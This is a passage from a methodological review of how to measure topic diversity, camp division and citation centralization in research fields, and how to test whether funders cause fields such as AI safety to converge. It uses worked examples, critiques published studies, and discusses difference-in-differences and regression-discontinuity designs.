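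The two measures can also rank fields differently. A field with half its papers on one topic and the other half spread evenly over fifty small ones has a Shannon effective number of 14.1 but a Simpson effective number of only 3.9. A field with five equal topics scores 5 on both, so it is narrower than the first field by Shannon but broader by Simpson. The Simpson figure is more useful for judging whether one approach has taken over, and the Shannon figure for judging whether minority approaches survive. Neither shows whether those approaches have enough people to make progress.

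Two fields can also have the same topic shares but differ in how similar their papers are. If each paper covers just one of four equally popular topics, each topic has 25% of the field. If every paper covers all four topics equally, each topic also has 25%, but the papers are all alike. Van Dam describes how ecologists separate these cases by treating total diversity as the average diversity within each sample multiplied by the diversity between samples. Here the first field has 1 × 4 and the second 4 × 1. Complaints of monoculture are about low diversity between papers. Gao and colleagues measured diversity within proposals, using entropy to calculate how many themes each one spanned. A funder could support thousands of proposals that each span many themes but all cover the same ones.

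### Taking account of similarity

None of these formulas includes disparity. Rao-Stirling diversity adds it by giving every pair of topics a distance *d*ᵢⱼ, from 0 for identical topics to 1 for completely different ones:

Δ = Σ*d*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ

The sum covers all ordered pairs, so it counts topics 1 and 2 and also topics 2 and 1. The result is the average distance between two papers picked at random. (Van Dam counts each pair once, which halves every score.)

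If all four topics are completely different from each other, Δ equals 1 minus the Simpson index, so it is 0.75 for the balanced field and 0.48 for the unbalanced one. If the balanced field's topics are instead only 0.2 apart, while the unbalanced field's remain completely different, the balanced field's score drops to 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, below the unbalanced field's.

| | Shares of 25/25/25/25 | Shares of 70/10/10/10 |
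|---|---|---|
| Shannon effective number | 4 | 2.56 |
| Simpson effective number | 4 | 1.92 |
| Rao-Stirling, all distances 1 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Rao-Stirling, balanced field's distances 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Including distance makes the result depend less on how a database divides topics. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (Rafols and Meyer, 2009) gives the example of a citation database with separate categories for nanoscience and general materials science. The distance between them is only 0.0354, compared with 0.1916 between general materials science and applied physics. If a database moved half of one topic in the balanced field into a new category 0.0354 away, the Shannon effective number would rise from 4 to 4.76 without any change in the research. Assuming that the original topics were completely different, Rao-Stirling diversity would rise only from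 0.750 to 0.751.

Someone has to choose the distances between topics, and Rafols and Meyer call that choice "inevitably value laden". For example, the same two alignment agendas might look far apart because they use different mathematics, or close together because both assume that a model's goals leave traces in its internal workings.

Rao-Stirling scores also tend to bunch together, which *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures* (2018) describes as low discriminating power. Converting the score into an effective number, 1/(1 − Δ), can remedy this. Scores of 0.90 and 0.95 look similar, but they correspond to 10 and 20 completely different topics. The balanced field with similar topics, which scored 0.15, has the equivalent of only 1.18. In *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, Leydesdorff (2018) objects to combining the properties without first separating variety from balance.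 He proposes measuring each property on a scale from zero to one before combining them. Reporting the separate figures is sensible either way, since a single score doesn't show whether a field has lost topics or concentrated on some of them.

Accounting for similarity between categories can reverse a trend. Van Dam used US census samples from 1850 to 2010 to measure the diversity of industries by employment. The effective number of industries rose from about 10 to about 80 by 1960, then fell. When van Dam adjusted for industries that employed people in the same occupations, however, the effective number declined steadily from 1900, going from roughly 10 to 4. Van Dam meant the analysis only as an illustration, but it shows how a growing list of research topics could hide increasing similarity between them.

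Van Dam also argues that distances between pairs are not enough to measure diversity. His example uses industries and occupations, but it works equally well for research agendas and their assumptions. Suppose three agendas each rest on three assumptions. If all three share one assumption and nothing else, there are seven distinct assumptions. If each pair shares a different assumption, there are six. In both cases, any two agendas share one of the five assumptions they hold between them, so Rao-Stirling diversity is identical. Van Dam's measure gives the first case a higher score, 2.08 against 1.89 out of a possible 3, because it contains more distinct assumptions.

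But the first case carries more of the risk that worries critics of monoculture, because a single false assumption could make all three agendas fail. In the second case, at least one agenda would always be unaffected. A diversity index therefore can't replace a list of what each agenda assumes.

### Measuring spread without a topic list

With text embeddings, researchers can measure how widely papers are spread without sorting them into topics. Hao and colleagues used a measure they call knowledge extent in their study of AI tools in science. They find the average position *c* of a set of papers and take the distance from *c* to the most remote paper:

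*KE* = max‖*x*ᵢ − *c*‖

where *x*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They call this the "diameter" of the set, though it is closer to a radius.

The measure doesn't require boundaries between topics, but it is sensitive to outliers. If 999 papers were close together and one was far away, that one would largely determine the result. The average distance between pairs of papers is less sensitive, and equals Rao-Stirling diversity when every paper is treated as its own topic. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents other measures that calculate an effective number from the similarity between items.

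In all these measures, papers count as similar if the embedding model places them close together. Hao and colleagues used SPECTER 2.0, a model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. Two papers may therefore lie close together partly because their authors belong to communities that cite each other. Researchers who want to study such communities directly can use network measures instead.

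### How narrowing can appear or disappear

A large sample looks more diverse than a small one from the same field. Suppose a field has 100 equally popular topics. A random sample of 100 papers will cover about 63 of them and have a Simpson effective number of about 50. A sample of 1,000 papers will cover nearly all of them and have an effective number of about 91. A fast-growing field can therefore narrow while its measured diversity rises. The usual solution is to draw the same number of papers from each year or group, many times over, and compare the average diversity.

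Even samples of the same size can differ in diversity by chance. Analysts can estimate by how much with a null model, a randomized version of the data. For example, they can shuffle the publication dates among the papers a thousand times and recalculate the change in diversity each time. If the real data show a larger fall in diversity than almost all the shuffled versions, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling doesn't correct bad topic labels, because each paper keeps its label.

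Measured diversity also depends on how finely the topic list divides the field. Splitting every topic into two equal halves doubles the effective number of topics, so figures from different lists are not comparable. Even a single list can bias comparisons between years. A topic model trained mostly on recent papers tends to draw fine distinctions within recent work and lump older work together. This makes the past look less diverse than it was, which can hide a narrowing.

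Changes in vocabulary can greatly affect a topic's measured share of a field. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted from 2017 to 2025. Of the 19,800 papers from 2025, about 1,296 (7%) had the exact topic "large language models", but 3,720 (19%) had a keyword containing "language model".

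Researchers also label topics in different ways. Khanbayov and Kurban note that researchers at ACL, a language-processing conference, tend to label papers by task, such as recognising names in a text, while those at ICML, a machine-learning conference, tend to label them by method. At ACL, the number of papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, while the number on machine translation, which had peaked in 2019, stayed flat. Some of the new papers may be about translation under a more fashionable label. If so, researchers have converged on a method but are still asking different questions, and a single list of labels cannot distinguish convergence on methods from convergence on questions.

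The corpus, the set of documents under study, determines who counts as part of the field. A corpus drawn from prestigious conferences may miss unfashionable work that appears elsewhere, and companies may not publish all their research. If the corpus starts to include neighbouring fields, the field will seem to broaden even if its original researchers are all moving towards the same problem.

An approach can lose share while gaining researchers if the rest of the field grows faster, so the number of people or papers is worth reporting alongside any index.

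### Diversity in AI research up to 2020

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) asked whether the success of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had crowded out other approaches to AI. They were particularly interested in the influence of technology companies. They used 1.84 million articles, dated up to August 2020, from arXiv, an online repository of research papers. To identify the AI papers, they started with four of arXiv's AI categories and added papers from other fields that used unusually many of the same technical terms.

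Their topic model produced 750 topics, of which they discarded 193, mostly because the words were too generic. They then measured diversity in three ways, calculating three versions of each measure. The first was balance, using the Simpson index and Shannon entropy. The second was Rao-Stirling diversity, with topics counted as close if they often appeared in the same papers. The third, from the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the distances between topics regardless of how many papers each has. A field with nearly all its papers on one topic could still score well on Weitzman's measure if a few papers covered very different topics.

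Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Because 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018, Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,000 papers from each year from 2010 to 2020. They also tried a different topic model with 200 to 400 topics, and a different way of identifying AI papers. The results were generally similar, though some versions showed a decline towards the end. They call this "broadly consistent" with a narrowing, but most of their measures levelled off after several years of broadening.

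They found a clearer difference between companies and everyone else. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers involving companies and 1,000 others, all from after 2015, and the company papers were less diverse on all three measures in every version. Companies concentrated on topics such as computer vision, language, advertising and recommendation systems, while academics did relatively more work on health and the ethics of AI.

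The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations that had published at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for the number of papers each published. Companies tended to score lower on the balance and Rao-Stirling measures of diversity, but the difference was more than about two standard errors from zero in only three of twelve versions of the comparison. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

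Companies accounted for less than a fifth of participation in AI research, and their share of publications had not grown much, so their papers alone can't explain the plateau. Companies may also have influenced other researchers, since papers involving a company received about twice as many citations on average. But Klinger and colleagues did not follow researchers before and after they worked with companies, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causation.

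The study also ends before large language models became the subject of a large share of the field's papers. In each year through 2022, Khanbayov and Kurban found a language-model keyword in fewer than 340 papers, at most 4% of the year's total. By 2025 the share was 19%. If those papers count as a single topic, the Simpson effective number for 2025 cannot exceed about 28, however varied the other papers are. But that ceiling depends on the grouping, and a paper on making language models safe has little in common with one on making them cheaper.

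### AI tools and the spread of scientific papers

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of natural science papers that used AI. They trained a language model to recognise such papers from their titles and abstracts, and checked it against expert judgements on 1,320 papers. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total. In each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, compared the knowledge extent of the two samples, and repeated this 1,000 times.

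The AI papers' spread was smaller by a median of 4.63%. This figure measures distance in the embedding space, not the share of topics that scientists abandoned. Knowledge extent depends on the most remote paper in each sample, so it helps that the team also calculated entropy. Entropy was also lower for AI papers in all six disciplines, so they were less evenly spread as well as less far apart.

The result held up in several checks. Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 23.6 million papers that also appear in a more selective database, with a different formula for distance, and with a simplified version of the embedding that had 135 dimensions instead of 768. They also divided topics into ten tiers according to how much funders favoured AI research on them, and AI papers were less spread out within every tier. The difference also remained when they divided topics by the availability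 of data, estimated from how often papers mentioned words such as "dataset". AI papers were more common in data-rich topics, but that preference can't fully explain why they were less spread out.

Part of the difference could come from the vocabulary AI papers share because they have a method in common. An embedding model may therefore place them closer together even if their scientific questions are just as varied. Comparing them with papers that share some other method would help show how much this matters. The team did this for citations, using nanotechnology papers, and it would be valuable to do the same for breadth.

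The study also does not show what the same scientists would have studied without AI, and it acknowledges that it cannot fully establish cause. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) makes a more direct before-and-after comparison and finds movement in the opposite direction in one area. It examines the effects of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold drew scientists towards neglected proteins, apparently by supplying missing information. Early-stage drug development has not shifted towards these proteins so far.

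## Measuring division and centralization in citation and co-authorship networks

Two fields can cover the same topics in the same proportions but differ in whether their researchers read one another or work together. To study these differences, investigators represent a field as a network, a set of points joined by links, and check whether the field has split into camps and whether a few papers or people dominate it.

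### What a link means

Suppose papers A and B both cite the older papers C and D. In a direct citation network, A and B each link to C and D. In a bibliographic coupling network, A and B are linked because they share references. In a co-citation network, C and D are linked because the same papers cite them both. *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (2019) measures the strength of a coupling link by the number of shared references, and the strength of a co-citation link by the number of papers that cite both.

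A direct citation shows that one author knew of another's work, though she may have cited it to disagree. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) argues that direct citations probably show which papers are related more accurately than the two indirect links, bibliographic coupling and co-citation. But papers from the same year have had little time to cite each other, so a fast-moving field can look more fragmented than it is. Bibliographic coupling largely avoids this problem, because a paper has its full list of references on the day it appears. Co-citation suits older work because, as *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out, it leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet.

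A co-authorship network links people who have written a paper together. Newman (2000), in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, built such networks for physics, biomedicine and computer science. Because people on a long author list may barely know each other, he had a paper with *n* authors add 1/(*n* − 1) to the strength of the link between any two of them. If two people wrote three papers together, with four, two and three authors, their link would have a strength of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or about 1.8.

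Two scientists who share a name may appear in a co-authorship network as one person, who then seems to connect distant parts of a field. Newman counted 1.09 million biomedical authors when he identified them by surname and first initial, and 1.52 million when he used surname and all initials. Co-authorship also misses influence between people who never collaborate, such as rival teams that cite each other in every paper.

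### Camps, dominant papers and bridges

Modularity measures how well a network divides into groups. If the network has *L* links, group *s* contains *l*ₛ of them, and its members' individual link counts add up to *d*ₛ, then

modularity = Σ[*l*ₛ/*L* − (*d*ₛ/2*L*)²]

Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if everyone kept the same number of links but had random partners. A network with 100 links, 45 inside each of two groups and 10 between them, has a modularity of 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40.

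Researchers usually don't know the camps in advance, so they use software to search for the division with the highest modularity. There are so many possible divisions that the software can find groups even in a random network. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered a network of 200 points with an average of four random links each. Such a network can typically be divided into seven groups, with about 63% of the links inside them, compared with 14% for groups chosen at random. That division has a modularity of about 0.49, higher than the 0.40 for the two real camps.

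A modularity score needs a null model. The usual one rewires the links at random but keeps the number of links at each point the same. Researchers run the same search for communities on the real network and many rewired ones, then check whether the real one scores higher. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, warn against the easier comparison with a random division of the same network. Random divisions score below zero on average, so almost any division that software finds will look good by comparison. Comparing a network with rewired versions can also mislead, because some networks with no obvious communities score far above their random versions, while others with clear communities do not, as *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes.

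Modularity can also hide small camps. McDiarmid and Skerman show that, in a network with L links, the division with the highest modularity never splits a connected cluster that is isolated from the rest of the network and has fewer than √(2L) links. In a network of 10,000 links, that limit is about 141, so two small research agendas joined by a single citation could count as one.

Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, requires labels from outside the network. If 90% of a field belongs to one camp and people choose collaborators at random, homophily will be 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. With equal camps it will be 50%. The assortativity coefficient corrects for this:

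*r* = (*h* − *h*₀) / (1 − *h*₀)

where *h* is the observed homophily and *h*₀ is the homophily expected from the number of links each group has. It is 0 when links ignore the groups and 1 when every link stays inside one.

Assortativity doesn't fully correct for group size when one group is much smaller than the other. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2022) examined collaboration between men and women in computer science. Assortativity rose from at most 0.06 in 1980 to 0.10 in 2010, which looks like growing separation. But women's share of the network rose from 11% to 21% over the same period, and a version of the measure adjusted for group size stayed at about 0.15. The group working on a small research agenda could likewise seem to become more cliquish as it grows, even if its members' habits haven't changed.

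The Gini coefficient of citations shows whether a few papers dominate a field. It is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper receives them all. Chance alone produces some inequality. If citations were assigned to papers at random, the coefficient would be about 0.52 with an average of one citation per paper and 0.18 with an average of ten. Comparisons between fields therefore need a null model that accounts for inequality due to chance.

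A bridging author connects people who would otherwise be far apart in the network. The standard measure, betweenness, counts how many of the shortest paths between other people run through that author. In many ordinary co-authorship networks, most of these paths run through a few people. Newman found that in a physics network, on average 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator. Randomly rewiring the network while keeping each person's number of links tests whether those numbers alone would produce the same concentration. Shuffling the camp labels while leaving the network unchanged tests whether the concentration is related to the camps.

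### AI safety and AI ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) applied these measures to the AI safety and AI ethics communities, which both want to prevent harm from AI. Safety researchers tend to study how to control advanced systems and avoid catastrophe, while ethics researchers tend to study present harms such as discrimination.

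Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard any that weren't mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled papers that matched only one set of keywords as safety or ethics accordingly, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. The co-authorship network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

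Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% among authors and 71.2% in a network that linked papers with authors in common. They compared the results with 1,000 versions each of two null models, one that shuffled the labels and one that rewired the links. The authors' homophily was higher than chance under both models. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily among the remaining authors rose to 90.7%.

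They describe the 83.1% as the share of all collaborations that join people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right, because under their own definitions homophily among exclusive authors would have to be 100%. If a safety-only author and an ethics-only author wrote a paper together, its keywords would count towards both their labels, and at least one of them would no longer be exclusive. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) are consistent with a count of just two groups, so the researchers may have assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards. The share expected by chance would then be about 51%, and *r* would be about 0.66, which is still a marked separation.

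Some of that separation comes from the labelling. Suppose every author has three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is labelled safety or ethics, and each author takes the label of most of their papers. Two authors who share one paper will have the same label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody has chosen a collaborator by subject. Shuffling labels among authors doesn't account for this. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among papers and then recompute the authors' labels.

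The evidence on bridges between the communities is weaker. Roytburg and Miller state in their summary that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections, but their detailed results are for the best-connected 5% of authors, not papers. The percentages below are the shares of shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers that ran through the best-connected authors.

| | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
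|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 5% would have carried 86.4% of the paths even if the labels had been random, so most of the concentration does not come from the divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because the top 5%'s share fell to 50.8% after they removed 200 authors. The share fell further in the rewired networks, to 18.3%.

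The evidence from network distances is mixed. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, so the ethics researchers don't look like a close-knit group.

The keywords may exaggerate the divide. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, though Roytburg and Miller describe interpretability and transparency as addressing the same problem. Researchers who study similar questions could therefore get different labels because they use different words. The safety list also contains general words such as "testing" and "validation". Human checkers agreed with the language model on more than 90% of its decisions about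 which papers to keep, but that doesn't test whether the keywords sorted the papers correctly.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review), partly to avoid counting the same work twice. Their data miss much alignment research, which often appears only as preprints, company reports or forum posts. Two ethics conferences supplied about a fifth of the papers they did include. The study will overstate the divide if safety and ethics researchers collaborate mainly on work that never reaches a conference, but it may understate the divide if the missing work comes mostly from close-knit safety groups.

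Dropping authors with only one paper removed 78% of the people and raised the share of mixed authors from 18.3% to 51.0%, partly because someone with more papers has more chances to match both lists. The restriction also removes many newcomers, who are important for studying whether funding has changed who enters a field.

### Separate camps and the range of ideas

Even a deep divide between safety and ethics would not show that either is a monoculture. Two camps that never collaborate have 100% homophily whether they pursue eight different agendas, four in each camp, or all pursue the same one. Merging the camps in the first case might broaden what each researcher knows, but it might also lead everyone to settle on the same two or three agendas.

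Newman treats separate camps as a good sign. The shortest path between two network scientists ran partly through work on another subject, which he took as evidence that people had entered the field from different backgrounds and so were more likely to hold independent opinions. Zollman's model offers some support, since sparse communication can stop researchers from abandoning a good idea after a few bad results, at least in small groups.

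To tell whether separation has narrowed a field, investigators would need to track topic diversity over time, both within each camp and across the whole field. Roytburg and Miller didn't do this. They also treat safety as a single category, so their results can't show whether, for example, researchers in scalable oversight have displaced those in agent foundations. They suggest that separate funding streams help sustain the divide, but they collected no data on funding.

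### Centralized communities and unreliable results

Camps are more worrying when everyone who supports a claim belongs to the same one. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, studied published claims that a drug or chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. They checked the claims against a separate programme in which robots tested thousands of compounds on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' results showed the same direction of effect, which would happen about half the time by chance.

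Danchev and colleagues studied 2,493 claims, each supported by several papers. They measured how centralized the community behind each claim was by applying the Gini coefficient to the number of papers each author had contributed. The odds that a claim would replicate were 0.36 times as high in the most centralized community as in the least centralized. Claims also replicated more often when the papers behind them had different authors, used different methods or cited different earlier work. Among widely supported claims, those from decentralized communities had about a 45% higher predicted probability of replicating.

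Danchev and colleagues found that papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared authors and 88.9% of the time if they didn't. Agreement within a close group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But this is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. If outsiders try to confirm a shaky claim, fail, and never publish, only papers by its original supporters will be left in the record.

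A larger study, *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025), tracked how far ideas spread beyond the people who started them in 28,504 biomedical subfields. It used co-authorship patterns to place papers in a "social space", where papers by closely connected researchers lie near each other, and measured the average distance between a subfield's papers and the papers that cited them. A short distance means that most citations came from researchers closely connected to the authors. The study also measured a similar distance based on subject matter.

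Subfields that stayed within a small social circle were more likely to collapse, meaning that their citations dropped suddenly and severely. Twenty years after its founding paper, a subfield in the bottom tenth for social spread had a 77.5% chance of having avoided collapse, compared with 90.9% for one in the top tenth. After adjusting for size, growth and past citations, Kang and colleagues found that subfields one standard deviation below average in social spread had 74% higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation above, and that spread across subjects mattered less.

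Their main example is research by Piero Anversa, who claimed that stem cells could regenerate damaged heart muscle. One of his group's best-known papers, from 2002, received 55% of its citations within five years, and the research citing it stayed close to his circle. Anversa and his collaborators sat on journal boards and NIH grant review panels. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the work, and in 2018 Harvard and an affiliated hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of false data. By contrast, an early paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12% of its citations in its first five years but spread steadily to other groups, and the research later won a Nobel Prize.

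Kang and colleagues define a collapse as a fall in citations. Such a fall doesn't prove that the findings were false, because a subfield may also lose attention once researchers have answered its question. Every subfield in the study was built around a paper by an elite scientist, so the results may not apply to work that began elsewhere. Kang and colleagues also accept that small, dense groups may be essential for starting risky projects, so a tight circle of supporters around a young research agenda isn't necessarily a warning sign.

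Their evidence on funding is suggestive. Collapse was more common where collaborators of elite scientists received a larger share of government health funding. In more than 80% of the collapsed subfields, papers acknowledged new grants after the collapse, so funders often kept paying for work after other researchers had lost interest.

Centralization can also accompany a broad range of topics. Ma, Mondragón and Latora (2015), in *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research*, analysed over 43,000 projects that Britain's main public funder of engineering and physical science supported from 1985 to 2013. They linked institutions that shared a grant and found a core of well-connected universities that worked together more than they did in rewired versions of the network. As the funder moved towards fewer, larger grants, the core shrank from over 25% of institutions to between 4% and 8%,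 and its members became more closely linked. Yet the universities most often in the core also worked in the most research areas. The study covers only one funder, so it can't show the effect of changing the number of funders.

### Large fields and the papers they keep citing

A field can also become centralized simply by growing. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They expected that researchers faced with too many new papers would rely on famous ones, and that few new ideas could build a following because so many would be competing for attention.

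The citation patterns fit this prediction. The most-cited 1% of papers in electrical engineering received 8.6% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Across all subjects, the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers were also more stable in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000.

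Some of that increase in stability may be statistical. A paper that averages 10 citations a year will often gain or lose three by chance, or 30%, which is enough to change its rank in a small field. One that averages 1,000 will usually vary by only about 3%. Chu and Evans also couldn't rule out that fields settle on a fruitful set of ideas as they mature, and that this helps them grow. They still found an association between the number of papers and these patterns after adjusting for time.

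Researchers who cite the same papers can study different questions. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, but it describes a way to measure protein that scientists can use in many kinds of research. Chu and Evans acknowledge that the field has progressed during that time.

These patterns can arise without a dominant funder. A fast-growing field could come to rely on a few famous papers even if its money came from a hundred sources. To attribute that pattern to a funder, researchers need to compare the field with others of similar size that have more funders.

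## Testing whether funders cause a field to converge

If a field's papers come to resemble its main funder's calls for proposals, the funder may have drawn researchers towards its priorities, or it may have written its calls to match what they were already doing. The resemblance is fairly easy to measure, but finding its cause requires a comparison with researchers whom the funder didn't influence, and a field with one dominant funder has few of them.

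### Measuring agenda convergence

Agenda convergence is a fall over time in the distance between the topics of different research groups, or between a field and its funder's priorities. To measure a field's distance from a funder, investigators sort the calls and the papers with the same topic list and compare each topic's share of the two. The simplest measure is overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for every topic:

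overlap = Σ min(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is topic *i*'s share of the calls and *q*ᵢ is its share of the papers.

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how well you could tell calls from papers by their topics alone. The formula is

*JSD* = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)

where *H* is Shannon entropy, *P* is the list of shares for the calls, *Q* is the list for the papers, and *M* is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the calls and papers have no topic in common.

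| | Calls | Papers at the start | Papers five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Topic B | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Topic C | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Overlap with calls | | 70% | 90% |
| Divergence from calls | | 0.075 | 0.008 |

The field in this example has converged on its funder and narrowed, with its Simpson effective number falling from 2.9 to 2.2. But a field that began with all its papers on topic A would have become broader by moving towards the same funder's mix. Researchers therefore need a diversity index as well as a convergence measure to tell whether a field has narrowed.

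Jensen-Shannon divergence can also compare research groups with each other. Groups with few papers will look different by chance, so the comparison needs a null model that shuffles papers among the groups. Unlike Rao-Stirling diversity, neither overlap nor Jensen-Shannon divergence accounts for similarity between topics.

The result can also depend on whether investigators compare the calls with funded projects or with published papers, because applicants have good reason to borrow a call's vocabulary. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) examined both projects and papers from health programmes run by the European Union and the NIH. Strategic funding clearly changed the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers.

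### Why a closer match proves little

Funders respond to what researchers already study, as well as influencing it. Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, points out that research councils set priorities with advice from the research community, and that successful scientists may suggest a priority or sit on the committee that reviews it. A topic that is already popular can therefore lead to a funding call, which will then match the published papers because the same people were involved in both.

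Discoveries and emergencies, such as the Zika outbreak of 2015–2016, can also change funded and unfunded research at the same time. Du, Head and Brede (2024), in *Integration vs segregation*, found that research on Zika, dengue and yellow fever, which the same mosquitoes spread, became much more closely connected from 2016, both among papers that named a funder and among papers that didn't. Practical conditions matter too. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* lists public health priorities and the availability of laboratory reagents among the reasons researchers change course or fail to.

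Checking whether funding calls or papers changed first helps only a little. Papers can appear years after the work began, so a funder that hears about the work from scientists can issue a call before the papers come out.

Topics also rise and fall without any targeting, so a sound test needs a normal rate of change to compare against. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* (Brady, Traag and colleagues) compared what grantees of Swiss, Norwegian and Danish funders published before and after their awards, in 100 programmes with a set topic and 70 without one. The initial results showed that publishing and targeted funding were closely aligned, which we would expect whether publishing followed funding or funding followed publishing.

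### Comparing funded and unfunded researchers

Imagine that half of a funder's grantees work on a topic when their grants begin, and 70% do five years later. Among similar researchers without grants, the figure goes from 50% to 65%. The topic was evidently becoming popular anyway, so funding explains at most 5 of the 20 points:

(70 − 50) − (65 − 50) = 5

Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It assumes that, without the grants, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If the funder picked people who were already about to switch, funding accounts for less than 5 points. Investigators usually check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate for several years beforehand, but this can't detect researchers who planned to switch and hadn't yet started. The difference could also be due to chance, since 5 points is only five people when each group has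 100 researchers.

But "at most" is wrong if funding also changed the unfunded group. Suppose many of its members moved to the topic in the hope of winning a grant, and only 55% of the group would have worked on it without the funder. Funding then raised the topic's share by 15 points among grantees and by 10 points in the unfunded group. The comparison still gives only 5 points, because it subtracts the second increase from the first.

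The unfunded group can also change because people leave. If 50 of 100 unfunded researchers work on the topic, and 23 of the others quit because they can't find money, the topic's share among those who remain rises from 50% to 65% (50 of 77), though nobody has changed topic. The comparison includes this selection effect in the background trend. Investigators can detect it only if they keep counting people who leave the field.

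Comparing funded and unfunded researchers can also overstate a funder's influence. If the unfunded researchers work in departments where the topic was falling out of favour for other reasons, part of the gap between the groups will wrongly appear to be an effect of funding.

### Applicants on either side of the cutoff

A grant competition can supply a better comparison group. If a panel ranks 100 proposals and funds the top 30, the applicants ranked 29th and 32nd are probably similar. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above such a cutoff with people just below it. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, describe a medical example in which guidelines recommended a lung scan for patients whose blood-test result was above 500 nanograms per millilitre. Patients who scored 495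 and 505 should be much alike, except that more of those above the cutoff had the scan, so a sudden difference in their later kidney function would probably be due to the scan.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff in a grant competition requires the panel's scores and a cutoff that nobody adjusted to favour particular applicants. It also requires many applicants near the cutoff, which a small field may not have. The result applies only to borderline applicants and provides little evidence about the strongest ones, who would have won anyway.

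For questions about convergence, the greater difficulty is that applicants on both sides of the funding cutoff have already read the call and written a proposal. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) separates the effect of receiving a reward from the effect of changing behaviour to qualify for it. A regression discontinuity measures only the effect of receiving the reward. If all applicants had reshaped their research to suit the funder, winners and losers would have changed equally, and the estimated effect would be zero despite the funder's strong influence.

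The design is better suited to detecting selection. Investigators could check whether narrow losers leave the field more often than narrow winners, and whether those who leave had been working on unusual topics. In a simulation in *Science Utopia?* (2026) with AI agents as the researchers, applicants just above and just below the cutoff went on to explore about equally. But all of them reapplied rather than quitting, so the simulation could not test whether losing pushes researchers out. Economists have also used a cutoff design on real competitions for US Air Force research contracts.

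The rules for dividing money can create similar comparisons. At the NIH, an application goes to reviewers who specialise in its area of science, but it competes for money with other applications about the same disease. Reviewers can therefore rate two proposals alike, but only one gets funded because its disease has a larger budget that year.

### Funders that arrive or leave

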